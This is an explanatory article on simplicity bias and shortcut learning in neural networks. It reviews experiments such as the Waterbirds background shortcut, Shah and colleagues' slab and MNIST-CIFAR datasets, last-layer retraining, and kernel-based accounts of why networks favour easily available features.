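# When simplicity bias makes neural networks learn shortcuts instead of general rules

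## What do "shortcut" and "simplicity bias" mean?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one to sort pictures, engineers give it example pictures with the right answers (the labels), and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels. The usual procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which goes through the examples in small random batches and after each batch shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The network generalises if its answers are also right for pictures that were not used in training.

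Large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so fitting the training examples does not explain why networks are so often right on new pictures. Many settings of the weights fit the same examples but give different answers on other inputs, so something in the training process has to favour some settings over others. A popular candidate is *simplicity bias*, the observed tendency of trained networks to fit data with simple functions. Researchers also use this tendency to explain a familiar failure, in which a network relies on an easily learned cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training examples and makes mistakes when it no longer does.

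### Birds and backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that isolates this failure. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either open water (ocean or lake) or forest. The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. In the training set they put 95% of each kind on the background that suits it and 5% on the other. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the dataset, gives the counts for the 4,795 training pictures:

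| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

Most of the vocabulary needed later fits on this example. The *training distribution* is the source from which the training examples come, here the procedure of pasting birds onto backgrounds in those proportions. Test pictures from the same source are *in-distribution*, and all other data are *out-of-distribution*, for instance a set in which half the birds of each kind stand on the wrong background. (A single gull in a forest proves nothing either way, since the original procedure also produces one now and then. The difference lies in how often.)

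A *feature* is a property of the input that can help predict the label, such as the background or the shape of the beak. A *rule* is the whole mapping from pictures to answers that a trained network computes, including its answers for pictures it never saw. By the counts above, a rule that answers "waterbird" when the background is water and "landbird" when it is land gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures right (95%) and the other 240 wrong. A *shortcut* is a rule that predicts well on the training distribution but fails on inputs the task was meant to cover. The background rule is a shortcut if the task is to tell birds apart wherever they are. A *general rule* gives the right answer across the whole intended domain, and here it would have to use the bird's body.

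Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network that had already been trained on other pictures. After one pass through the data, it scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst of the four groups in the table. A pure background rule would score 95% on average and 0% on the worst group, so at this stage the network was close to following that rule. After 300 passes, it classified every training picture correctly, including all 240 exceptions. On new pictures, it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. That average weights each group by its share of the training set, so it measures in-distribution accuracy.

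So the network learned neither of the two pure rules. It fitted the exceptions in its training data but did little better than a coin toss on new pictures of the hardest type. When Sagawa and colleagues added a heavy penalty on large weights, a common stand-in for a penalty on complexity, average accuracy stayed at 95.7% and worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. This suggests that more pressure towards simplicity brings the result closer to the background rule, but it is not conclusive. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so some of the errors may come from a bias towards the more common answer. These results are from 2019, but the problem has not gone away. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, reports a worst-group accuracy of 52.3% for training on a random selection of the same pictures.

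### The 2020 account of shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularise the word "shortcut". It argued that many seemingly separate failures in the field were instances of one phenomenon. In one of its examples, a network failed to recognise cows away from grass. In another, a pneumonia detector had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token visible on the image, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

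"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" classifies rules by the tests they pass. Only some rules fit the training examples. Some of these also do well on new in-distribution data, and the rest have overfitted. Both shortcuts and the intended rule pass these two tests, but only the intended rule also does well on suitably chosen out-of-distribution data. An in-distribution test, which most benchmarks used in 2020, therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

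Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network learned position, and when the experimenters moved the shapes around, its accuracy dropped to chance. Nothing in the training data marks shape as the right answer. *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the paper in The Gradient, says that shape and position are both valid solutions to the problem as posed, and that the strong intuition in favour of shape comes from humans.

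Geirhos and colleagues argue that the network learned position because networks learn whatever is easiest. They say four things together determine what is easy: the architecture, the training data, the quantity that training minimises, and the optimisation procedure. They include simplicity bias under the optimisation procedure, writing that SGD and its variants bias networks towards simple functions. They do not claim to know how the four interact.

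*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut more strictly, as a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input and has a shorter description. This definition is convenient for proofs, but it makes every shortcut simpler than the intended rule by definition. It also excludes the plain background rule, which gets 240 training pictures wrong. Under the looser definition, a shortcut is any rule that does well on the training distribution and fails where it was meant to work, so whether a given shortcut is simple remains an open question.

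### Simplicity as a weight on rules

Describing a preference for simplicity exactly requires a measure of simplicity. The usual measure is *description length*, the number of bits a rule takes up when written in some fixed binary code. A *simplicity prior* is a weighting of rules, fixed before seeing any data, that gives simpler rules more weight. In the standard version, a rule of length L gets the weight 2<sup>−L</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. If the background rule took 10 bits and the anatomy rule 20, their weights would be 1/1,024 and roughly one in a million, giving odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of the background rule. Real descriptions of either rule would be much longer, but only the difference in length affects the odds.

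The weights may not add up to more than one, so, as Yang and colleagues explain, at most 2<sup>k</sup> rules can have a description of k bits or fewer. Short rules need fewer examples because there are few of them.

Suppose a learner picks the shortest rule consistent with everything it has seen. A bad rule can fit by luck. A rule that errs on a tenth of all pictures classifies 100 random examples without a mistake about three times in 100,000. There are at most about a thousand rules of 10 bits or fewer, so the chance that any rule that bad fits all 100 examples is below 3%. There may be a million rules of 20 bits or fewer, and keeping the chance equally low then takes about 166 examples. In general, the number of examples required grows in proportion to the bits, plus an allowance for how certain one wants to be. Yang and colleagues state this as a formal bound. The argument covers only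 mistakes on pictures from the training distribution, so it offers no assurance about gulls in forests if the pictures start to come from somewhere else.

How short a rule is depends on the fixed code used to describe it. In a language with a ready-made symbol for "water in the picture", the background rule is very short. In a language designed by an ornithologist, with symbols for webbed feet and hooked beaks, the anatomy rule might well be shorter. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Any two languages that can express every computable procedure can emulate each other, so the lengths they assign differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of the translation program. But as Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction*, this constant becomes negligible only as a stream of data grows. For a particular object, the gap between its lengths in two languages can be arbitrarily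 large, depending on which languages one picks.

For a network, the nearest thing to a language is presumably its architecture together with the way it is trained. The network in the star-and-moon experiment, for example, was fully connected, meaning that each unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken the position shortcut. For that network, a different rule would be the simple one, even though the pictures were the same.

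### The observed bias, the prior and the advice

It is easy to slide between three claims about simplicity, and a good deal of confusion in this literature comes from doing so.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) describe simplicity bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* as the tendency of standard training procedures such as SGD to find simple models, and complain that other authors leave "simple" vague. Experiments must determine whether networks have this tendency and how strong it is.

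A simplicity prior is a mathematical object. We can calculate what a learner with this prior should conclude from given data, whether or not any neural network behaves that way.

Occam's razor is the advice to choose the simpler hypothesis, other things being equal. Its justification is contested. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) defends it on the ground that certain guarantees about learning are available only to a method that trades off fit against simplicity, but concedes that no result conclusively rules out another method with similar guarantees. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) is more sceptical. Its authors know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single model, in any sense of simplicity, to good generalisation.

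This doesn't quite contradict the counting argument above, because guarantees that start from a prior are useful only when the rules that fit the data turn out to be short under that prior. They therefore depend on the assumption that the chosen language suits the problem. Sterkenburg has a related doubt about Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and is often presented as a rigorous form of Occam's razor. It is provably reliable because it gives some weight to every such hypothesis, and he is unsure what the preference for short ones adds.

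These distinctions affect what an experiment can show. If networks ignore the bird in a picture and classify it by the water, that is evidence about trained networks. It counts against a 2<sup>−L</sup> prior only if a learner with that prior would have done the same, and it is even further from refuting the advice.

### Credit and blame

Researchers first credited simplicity bias with helping neural networks generalise. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) traces this view to papers such as *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) and to work by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), who argued that deep learning generalises because the map from weights to functions is biased towards simple functions. Nakkiran et al. (2019) added that SGD learns functions of increasing complexity as training proceeds. On this view, a network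 that could have memorised its examples finds the underlying pattern instead, because the pattern is simpler.

By 2020, researchers also suspected that this preference for simple functions led networks to learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues listed it among the sources of shortcuts, and Shah and colleagues considered it the main one. This raises the question of how the same preference could explain why networks get some new pictures right and others wrong.

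Simplicity bias gets both credit and blame partly because people judge it by different tests. The water background is a simple pattern that holds across the training distribution, so a network that learns it will do well on new pictures from the same source, as the 93.8% after one pass shows. The network does worse when the pictures change. Marty and colleagues likewise describe simplicity as helping in-distribution and hurting out-of-distribution. But Shah and colleagues argue that it can also lower accuracy on in-distribution data, because networks trained on their synthetic datasets kept to the simplest feature even when more complex ones predicted the label better.

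This leaves two ways to understand a network that classifies birds by their background. Shah and colleagues consider it a failure, because the bias is so extreme that the network ignores good evidence, which a sensible preference for simplicity would not do. Marty and colleagues hold that, when data are scarce, settling for a simple shortcut is "not a failure of the learner". Suppose a background rule is right 95% of the time and a rule based on anatomy takes many more bits to state. A learner that trades off bits against errors should use the background rule until there are enough errors to justify the longer rule. If that is right, the prior is working as it should, and people are wrong to expect it to favor the rule they had in mind.

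## Do networks ignore a complex feature that predicts equally well?

In ordinary photographs, it is hard to tell which of two features is simpler or how much each contributes to an answer, so Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they controlled both. Their motivating example is telling white swans from bears, where colour is a simple cue that works for most pictures but fails on polar bears, while shape is almost perfect but requires a more complicated boundary. In their main experiments, they equalised *predictivity*, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label on the training distribution. Every feature in the synthetic data, simple or complex, predicts the label perfectly, so none is more accurate than another.

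### Features made of slabs

Each feature in the synthetic data is a single number. In a *linear* block, one class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the other has values between −1 and −0.1, so a threshold at zero separates them. In a *k-slab* block, the values fall into k separate intervals that alternate between the classes. For example, a 3-slab block has negative examples in the middle and positive examples on both sides.

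Shah and colleagues measure the simplicity of a feature by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy with that feature alone. A linear block needs one piece and a k-slab block needs k − 1, so a 5-slab feature needs four and a 7-slab feature needs six. Other measures of simplicity exist, but experimenters can set this one exactly.

They combined the blocks into inputs of 50 numbers and rotated the data at random, so that no one number corresponds to one feature. LMS-5 has one simple feature, which is linear, and 49 complex 5-slab features. In MS-(5,7), the simple feature is a 5-slab one and the 49 complex features are 7-slab. If networks ignore the 5-slab features in LMS-5 but use the one in MS-(5,7), they can't be ignoring them because they are unable to learn them.

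A third dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, uses the same design with images. Shah and colleagues made each image by joining a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Images in one class show a zero and a car, and those in the other show a one and a truck. The digit is the simple feature and the vehicle is the complex one. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

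### Shuffling one feature at a time

To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues take labeled test examples and replace the value of one feature in each with a value drawn from the data without regard to the label, leaving everything else unchanged. The feature still takes the same range of values, but it no longer carries any information about the label. They then measure how the network's scores change on the altered examples. For the collages, they pair each photograph with a random digit and, in a separate test, each digit with a random photograph.

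The main measure is the AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 1.0 if the network scores every positive example above every negative one, and about 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to the labels and both classes are equally common. If shuffling a feature brings the AUC down to 0.5, the network depends on that feature completely. If shuffling changes neither the AUC nor the scores, the network's output does not depend on the feature.

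| Dataset | Simple feature | Complex features | AUC, simple feature shuffled | AUC, all complex features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | linear | 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | 5-slab | 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | digit | vehicle | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The results on synthetic data cover fully connected networks, convolutional networks and GRUs (a type of network designed for sequences), and the results on collages cover four standard image networks. A network with 2,000 hidden units, trained on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, still relied only on the simple one.

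The distribution of the network's scores hardly changed when 49 features contradicted the one it relies on. This is perhaps more surprising than the AUC, because one might expect the network to become less confident even if its answer stays the same. Shah and colleagues point out that such stable scores are a problem for any method that uses a network's confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Networks could learn the complex features when the simple one was removed. Shah and colleagues found that they then reached 100% accuracy on the slabs with the same number of examples. GoogLeNet, one of the four image networks, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. With both features present, networks still ignored the complex one when the researchers changed the optimiser, the activation function (the non-linear step inside each unit) or the digit-vehicle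 pairing, added weight penalties or dropout (randomly switching off units during training), or scaled the initial weights up or down by a factor of ten.

Training a network on the complex feature first changed the outcome somewhat. Shah and colleagues trained a network on slabs alone, blended its weights with random ones, and then trained the result on data that also contained a linear feature. When the blend was at least half random, the network ended up using only the linear feature. With a larger share of slab-trained weights, it kept some of its dependence on the slabs, though much less than before. Even the unblended slab-trained network, which had already solved the task, began to use the linear feature as well.

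### Why the slab gets no weight

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, using simplified data. The label y is +1 or −1, and the first input equals y. The second input is a 3-slab feature, which is 0 for negative examples and randomly +1 or −1 for positive ones. The remaining d − 2 inputs are random noise.

The network computes

f(x) = Σ<sub>j</sub> v<sub>j</sub> · ReLU(w<sub>j</sub> · x),

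where ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The output weights v<sub>j</sub> are fixed and only the first-layer weights w<sub>j</sub> change. The theorem assumes that these start out small and random, that d is large, and that training takes a fixed number of steps on large batches of fresh examples. It also assumes the hinge loss, which penalises an example until its score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Under these conditions, with high probability, the network makes almost no errors on new data, and its weights on the linear input exceed those on the slab input by a factor of order √d. The slab weights barely move from where they started. This holds even for very wide networks, with a number of hidden units up to about d²/log d.

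In the proof, every example still incurs a penalty early in training, so each hidden unit's weights move in the direction of the average of y times the input, taken over the examples that activate the unit. For the linear input, y times the input is always +1, so every example pushes the weight the same way. For the slab input, it is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 with equal chance for positive ones, so the pushes nearly cancel as long as the unit activates about equally often on both sides of the slab. By the time a larger imbalance could develop, the linear weights have brought all the scores close to 1, where the penalty vanishes and little error remains to correct.

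The theorem explains the result in its simplest case, but it does not cover deep networks or many slabs at once. One of the paper's reviewers wondered whether cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, might be responsible instead of the training procedure. The theorem uses a different loss, so cross-entropy can't be the only cause.

### Ensembles and adversarial training

Training several networks independently and averaging their answers can improve accuracy if the networks rely on different features. This happened when all the features were equally complex 5-slabs and there were too few examples to learn them well. Individual networks reached about 75% accuracy, but they had learned different slabs, and ensembles of five and ten improved on them by roughly 15 and 20 points. When the data contained a simpler linear feature, even a noisy one, every network relied on it and made the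 same mistakes, so averaging gained nothing.

Adversarial training, the standard defence against small malicious changes to an input, did not make networks use the more complex features either. It trains a network on examples altered in the most damaging way within a set limit. Shah and colleagues built a dataset with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs, in which a network could withstand changes of up to 0.30 by using the 5-slabs, or 0.62 by using all twenty features. The networks learned to withstand changes of up to about 0.25 by using the 5-slabs alone. With limits of 0.30 or more, training failed and accuracy dropped to 50%.

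On the collages, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered inputs from about zero to at least 98%. According to the paper's text, the networks still ignored the vehicle, but the accompanying table gives accuracies of about 50% with the photographs shuffled, which would mean the networks relied on the vehicle. The column is probably mislabelled, but the synthetic data are safer evidence.

### Networks that depend on a few directions

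The shuffling test requires someone to know in advance what the features are. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity bias using directions in input space instead of named features. A network shows the bias if its output depends almost entirely on a projection of the input onto a few directions, even though the part of the input outside those directions would be enough to train another accurate network. Without the second condition, the definition would also cover a network that had discarded only useless information.

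They prove that the bias occurs for a much broader class of data than Shah and colleagues' theorem covers. The features must be independent of one another given the label. Exactly one feature, the linear one, must separate the classes with a single cut and a sufficient gap, and at least one other must separate them with a more complicated boundary. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer then ends up using only the linear feature, however many others there are.

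This proof complicates Shah and colleagues' argument that relying on one feature sacrifices *margin*, the distance between the examples and the decision boundary, because a rule that used every feature would keep the boundary farther away. Morwani and colleagues measure margin differently, as the smallest score in favour of the right answer when the overall size of the weights is fixed. By that measure, the network that uses only the linear feature has the largest possible margin. Roughly speaking, a hidden unit aligned with the linear feature can respond to all the positive examples, while one aligned with a slab feature may respond to only some of them, so it achieves less with the same amount of weight. Training in this setting maximises this second kind of margin rather than the distance to the boundary, which is what protects against small changes to the input.

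Morwani and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used it to turn each picture into 2,048 numbers. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on these numbers, then looked for a few directions in the 2,048-dimensional space that determined the small network's answers. The test sets included the waterbirds pictures and Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the type of initialisation that their main theorem covers.

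| Dataset | Directions kept | Unaltered | Everything else shuffled | Kept directions shuffled | New network trained on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.05 | 89.94 | 49.53 | 91.35 |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.52 | 75.89 | 9.33 | 71.93 |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.88 | 91.47 | 62.51 | 89.92 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.69 | 94.15 | 55.20 | 98.95 |

Three of the 2,048 directions almost entirely determine whether the network classifies a bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The 62.51% figure is close to chance because more than three-quarters of the birds are landbirds, so two birds picked at random often share a label. But the other 2,045 directions are enough to train a second network that is nearly as accurate.

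This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single direction can combine several features. Any linear classifier for two classes depends on one direction, which may be a weighted mixture of all 2,048 numbers and include both background and beak. The theorem's setup makes the important direction coincide with one feature, but nothing guarantees this for real pictures. The network also depended more on the other directions than networks did in the slab experiments. Shuffling those directions changed its scores by 25% to 39% of their size, even where its answers stayed the same.

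Morwani and colleagues used the finding to build ensembles, with a method they call OrthoP. They train one network, identify the main directions in its first-layer weights, remove those directions from the data, train a second network on what remains, and average the two networks' scores. On waterbirds, two independently trained networks made largely the same mistakes, with a diversity score of 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. OrthoP raised the score to 14.53. Its ensembles were also more robust to random noise added to the 2,048 numbers. This is a mild test, though, and does not show that they would do better on a gull in a forest.

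### What the toy data can support

The NeurIPS reviewers of Shah and colleagues' paper disagreed about how much its experiments proved. One called the case for a strong simplicity bias very convincing. Another argued that one can always construct a dataset on which an algorithm with a given bias will fail, so the interesting question is whether real data resemble such a dataset. The same reviewer doubted that the collages alone could show this and asked why digits should count as less complex than photographs. A third liked the collages but thought the paper used "explains" too freely, and lowered its score when the authors' reply did not resolve the matter.

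The objection about construction is correct, but it doesn't make the results trivial. Some dataset was bound to defeat a biased learner, but it wasn't obvious beforehand that common networks would give exactly no weight to 249 features that predict the label well. Shah and colleagues go beyond these results when they suggest that the same effect explains failures on natural images. That claim also requires spurious features in the real world to be simple, which they openly state as a hypothesis.

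The equal-predictivity experiments show that networks strongly prefer the simple feature, but not that this preference is excessive. In LMS-5 the linear feature classifies every example correctly, so adding a slab to the rule would use extra bits and remove no errors. A learner that followed a simplicity prior would also leave the slabs out. And as with the stars and moons, nothing in the training data marks the vehicle as the intended answer. Shah and colleagues' further experiment, in which the simple feature is noisy and the complex ones are perfect, could show an excessive preference.

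The trade-off between bits and errors that Marty and colleagues describe supports the same conclusion. In their experiments on partly synthetic data, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training data grew. If both features predict perfectly, however, the complex one saves no errors, so by this reasoning no amount of data would make a network switch. The 2020 results concern complex features that add nothing to accuracy on the training distribution, so "networks ignore complex features" is too broad a summary of them.

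Later papers have mostly accepted the finding but questioned how widely it applies. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of how networks learn features hidden in noise, still cites Shah and colleagues as showing that the bias can be extreme and that common remedies are of limited use against it. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) criticises earlier work for applying measures of the bias mainly to simple networks and low-dimensional inputs, without checking the measures on large models.

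Shah and colleagues attribute the bias to the training procedure, but *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites work on untrained networks that traces it to the architecture, particularly ReLU units. This explanation is hard to reconcile fully with the slab experiments, where replacing ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, made no difference. Perhaps the activation function matters only when it differs more from the usual ones. The 2025 paper goes beyond those by learning new activation functions to fit particular datasets.

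### A feature can be represented and not used

The shuffling test shows only whether a network's output depends on the vehicle. Even if it doesn't, the network might distinguish cars from trucks in its middle layers and then give that information no weight in its output.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested for this kind of gap. They trained an image classifier in the ordinary way, then retrained only its last layer on a small set of pictures in which the misleading correlation did not hold. For waterbirds, these are pictures where the background does not indicate the bird. The method matched or beat the best results of the time on popular benchmarks for spurious correlations. The last layer only computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so retraining it cannot supply information that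 the earlier layers have lost. Those layers must therefore have already represented the bird well enough.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes that the second stage needs a set of examples balanced across the groups, so somebody has to know which correlation to break. Both papers nonetheless make the distinction useful in practice. Retraining the last layer takes little compute and can make a network use a feature it already represents, but if the network never represented the feature, the earlier layers must learn something new.

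The waterbirds classifier is trained under different conditions from the slab and collage networks. It usually starts from a network trained on ImageNet, so it has useful information about birds before it is trained on images with pasted backgrounds. This resembles the head start that let some of Shah and colleagues' networks retain their slabs. Preserving or developing features of the bird also helps the classifier fit the 240 exceptions to the background rule, whereas the collages have no such exceptions because their digit and vehicle always agree.

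Yunis (2026), in the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, provides more direct evidence on the collages. Yunis trained networks in successive rounds with a form of projected gradient descent designed to make them learn a wider range of features. He then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity, to identify the vehicle from the middle layers. The probes did substantially worse on networks from early rounds than on those from late ones. This suggests that the early networks neglected the vehicle well before the last layer, although they may still have represented it to some degree. On out-of-distribution image tests, however, where Yunis trained linear classifiers on the networks' features, ensembles built with this method did no better than ensembles of independently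 trained networks.

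## What makes a feature simple for a network?

Shah and colleagues knew which of their features was simpler because they had built the features and could count the linear pieces each one needed. Nobody can make that count for a feature in a photograph, such as the lake behind a gull. The count also doesn't depend on the network, although the stars and moons example suggests that a feature can be easy for one architecture to learn and useless to another. Other researchers have therefore looked for measures that take the network into account.

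| Measure | What researchers compute | What it should predict |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | The fewest linear pieces a classifier needs to reach the best accuracy with one feature alone | Which feature a trained network uses |
| Linear decodability | How accurately a linear classifier can read the feature from the activity of an untrained network | Which feature training preserves |
| Learning speed | How quickly a network fits labels that follow the feature | Which feature a network picks up first when several are present |
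| Kernel eigenvalue | How strongly training steps on different examples reinforce one another for a given pattern of answers | Learning speed, before any training |
| Smallest network | The number of weights in the smallest network of one family that can fit the labels | The order in which networks prefer features |
| Volume of parameter space | How much of the space of possible weights leads to rules based on the feature | How often training ends in such a rule |

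These measures can help predict which feature a network will use only if researchers can take them independently of which feature it ends up using. If "simple" meant only "whatever the network ended up using", simplicity bias would be true by definition.

### Reading features from an untrained network

An untrained network, whose weights are random, already carries a good deal of information about its input. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained linear classifiers to read an object's colour, shape or texture from the upper layers of untrained image networks. In both architectures they tried, colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. On a second dataset, where chance accuracy was 4.3%, they could read shape and texture with over 60% accuracy from one layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network. They suggested that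 these figures reflect the architecture's biases and might predict which features survive training.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) summarises experiments in which Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on pairs of equally predictive features. The networks typically favoured whichever feature had been easier to read from the network before training. In some cases, they also relied on a less predictive feature that was linearly related to the label over a more predictive one that was not. This goes further than the main slab experiments, where networks could ignore the complex features without losing accuracy.

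### Setting predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and colleagues distinguish predictivity from *availability*, which is how easily a given network can extract and use a feature. They built datasets in which they could vary each independently.

Each example starts as a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two numbers, the potential shortcut feature z<sub>s</sub> and the core feature z<sub>c</sub>. Both numbers are normally distributed with variance 1 and mean +μ for positive examples or −μ for negative ones. The best guess of the label from one number alone is that number's sign, so predictivity is the probability that the sign matches the label. A μ of about 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a μ of about 1.04 gives 0.85. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6.

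The network never sees these two numbers directly. It receives 100 numbers,

x = α<sub>s</sub>w<sub>s</sub>z<sub>s</sub> + α<sub>c</sub>w<sub>c</sub>z<sub>c</sub>,

where w<sub>s</sub> and w<sub>c</sub> are random directions of length 1. The factor α is the feature's *amplification*. Raising it stretches the feature's range in the input without adding any information about the label. The other way to change availability is *nesting*, which passes a feature through a random network with a chosen number of tanh layers before adding it to the input. The feature remains recoverable, but the more layers there are, the more the trained network has to undo.

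Some use of the less predictive feature may be justified, so Hermann and colleagues compare each network with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors possible on the distribution. They test both on a grid of 900 combinations of z<sub>s</sub> and z<sub>c</sub> and compute each one's *reliance*, which is +1 for a classifier that follows only the shortcut feature and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

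When the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut feature 0.85, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight. Its accuracy is about 91%, compared with 90% for the core feature alone and 85% for the shortcut feature alone. A network that relies mainly on the shortcut feature therefore loses accuracy even on the training distribution.

Hermann and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks, eight layers deep and 128 units wide, on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. An amplification ratio of 64 produced a bias at a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, and at those settings the bias grew with more layers.

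Linear networks, which have no activation function, stayed fairly close to the optimal classifier. ReLU and tanh networks were more biased on the same data. Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. When the experimenters kept the amplification equal but nested the core feature under more layers, networks relied more on the other feature.

Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. They drew a circle and a square on each image, using z<sub>s</sub> to set the colour of the circle and z<sub>c</sub> to set the colour of the square. The circle's area, or *pixel footprint*, took the place of amplification. As the circle grew, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on it more. At an availability ratio of four, the circle had more influence than it should have, even when it was less predictive than the square.

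They also made versions of the waterbirds data in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time and the background matched it at varying rates. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than a Bayes-optimal classifier's would. Some of this gap may come from a shortage of data, because the network starts from random weights and learns what a waterbird looks like from only 1,200 pictures, whereas the optimal classifier knows the distribution by definition.

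Changing the pictures gives better evidence. Accuracy on birds on mismatched backgrounds rose when the experimenters enlarged the bird, and also when they blanked out patches of the background, removed its colour, blurred it or added noise to it. None of these changes altered how often the background agreed with the label.

### Why amplification affects training

A training step on one picture also changes the network's answers to other pictures. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) measures how much. For two inputs, it is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, one taken at each input. In a very wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so researchers can calculate in advance how training will proceed.

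They do this by splitting the labels into the kernel's eigenvectors, which are patterns of answers across the training examples that the network learns independently of one another. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give the formula for squared error. The part of the error that remains along pattern i after time t is

e<sup>−ηλ<sub>i</sub>t</sup>

times its initial size, where η is the learning rate and λ<sub>i</sub> is the pattern's eigenvalue. Suppose one pattern has an eigenvalue ten times as large as another's. By the time the network has removed 99% of the error on the first, 63% of the error on the second is still there.

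Hermann and colleagues use the kernel to explain why amplification biases ReLU networks and leaves linear ones alone. They assume an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and examples that lie very close to the centre of their class, and they replace the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. They then calculate how sensitive the learned function is to a small change in each feature's amplification. In a linear network the two sensitivities are always equal. In a ReLU network, the difference between them has the same sign as

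α<sub>s</sub>²μ<sub>s</sub>² − α<sub>c</sub>²μ<sub>c</sub>²,

so the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the shortcut feature comes out ahead as soon as its amplification is about 1.24 times the other's. This gives the direction of the bias and says little about its size. The two sensitivities agree up to the eighth derivative and first differ at the ninth, so the bias could be tiny near the threshold.

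Lim and colleagues study a different source of shortcuts, in which most of the training examples share a misleading feature. They model the data as clusters, such as a large one for waterbirds on water and a small one for waterbirds on land, and train a linear network. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles and have length 1, the eigenvalue for a cluster is π + σ², where π is its share of the examples and σ² is the average variance within clusters. After training, the cluster's weight in the network's output has size

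π / (π + σ²).

For two clusters with shares of 47.5% and 2.5%, a variance of 0.1 gives weights of 0.83 and 0.20, so the large cluster dominates. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are 1.00 and 0.96. The network still learns the large cluster faster, but the small one ends up with almost the same weight. Lim and colleagues therefore call the assumption of tightly packed examples, on which Hermann and colleagues' proof depends, "somewhat risky".

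The two papers seem to disagree about whether linear networks are biased because they define bias differently. Lim and colleagues' weights describe the linear function that best fits the training distribution under squared error, so a linear network that favours the large cluster is doing as well by that measure as a linear rule can. Hermann and colleagues, however, count a network as biased only if it relies on a feature more than is optimal.

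Lim and colleagues also tested whether shortcuts come from training for a large margin. They added a penalty on large outputs, which removes the pressure to enlarge the margin. As the penalty grows, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared error produces. That boundary still leans towards the large clusters, so the margin can't be the only cause of shortcuts, at least in this setting.

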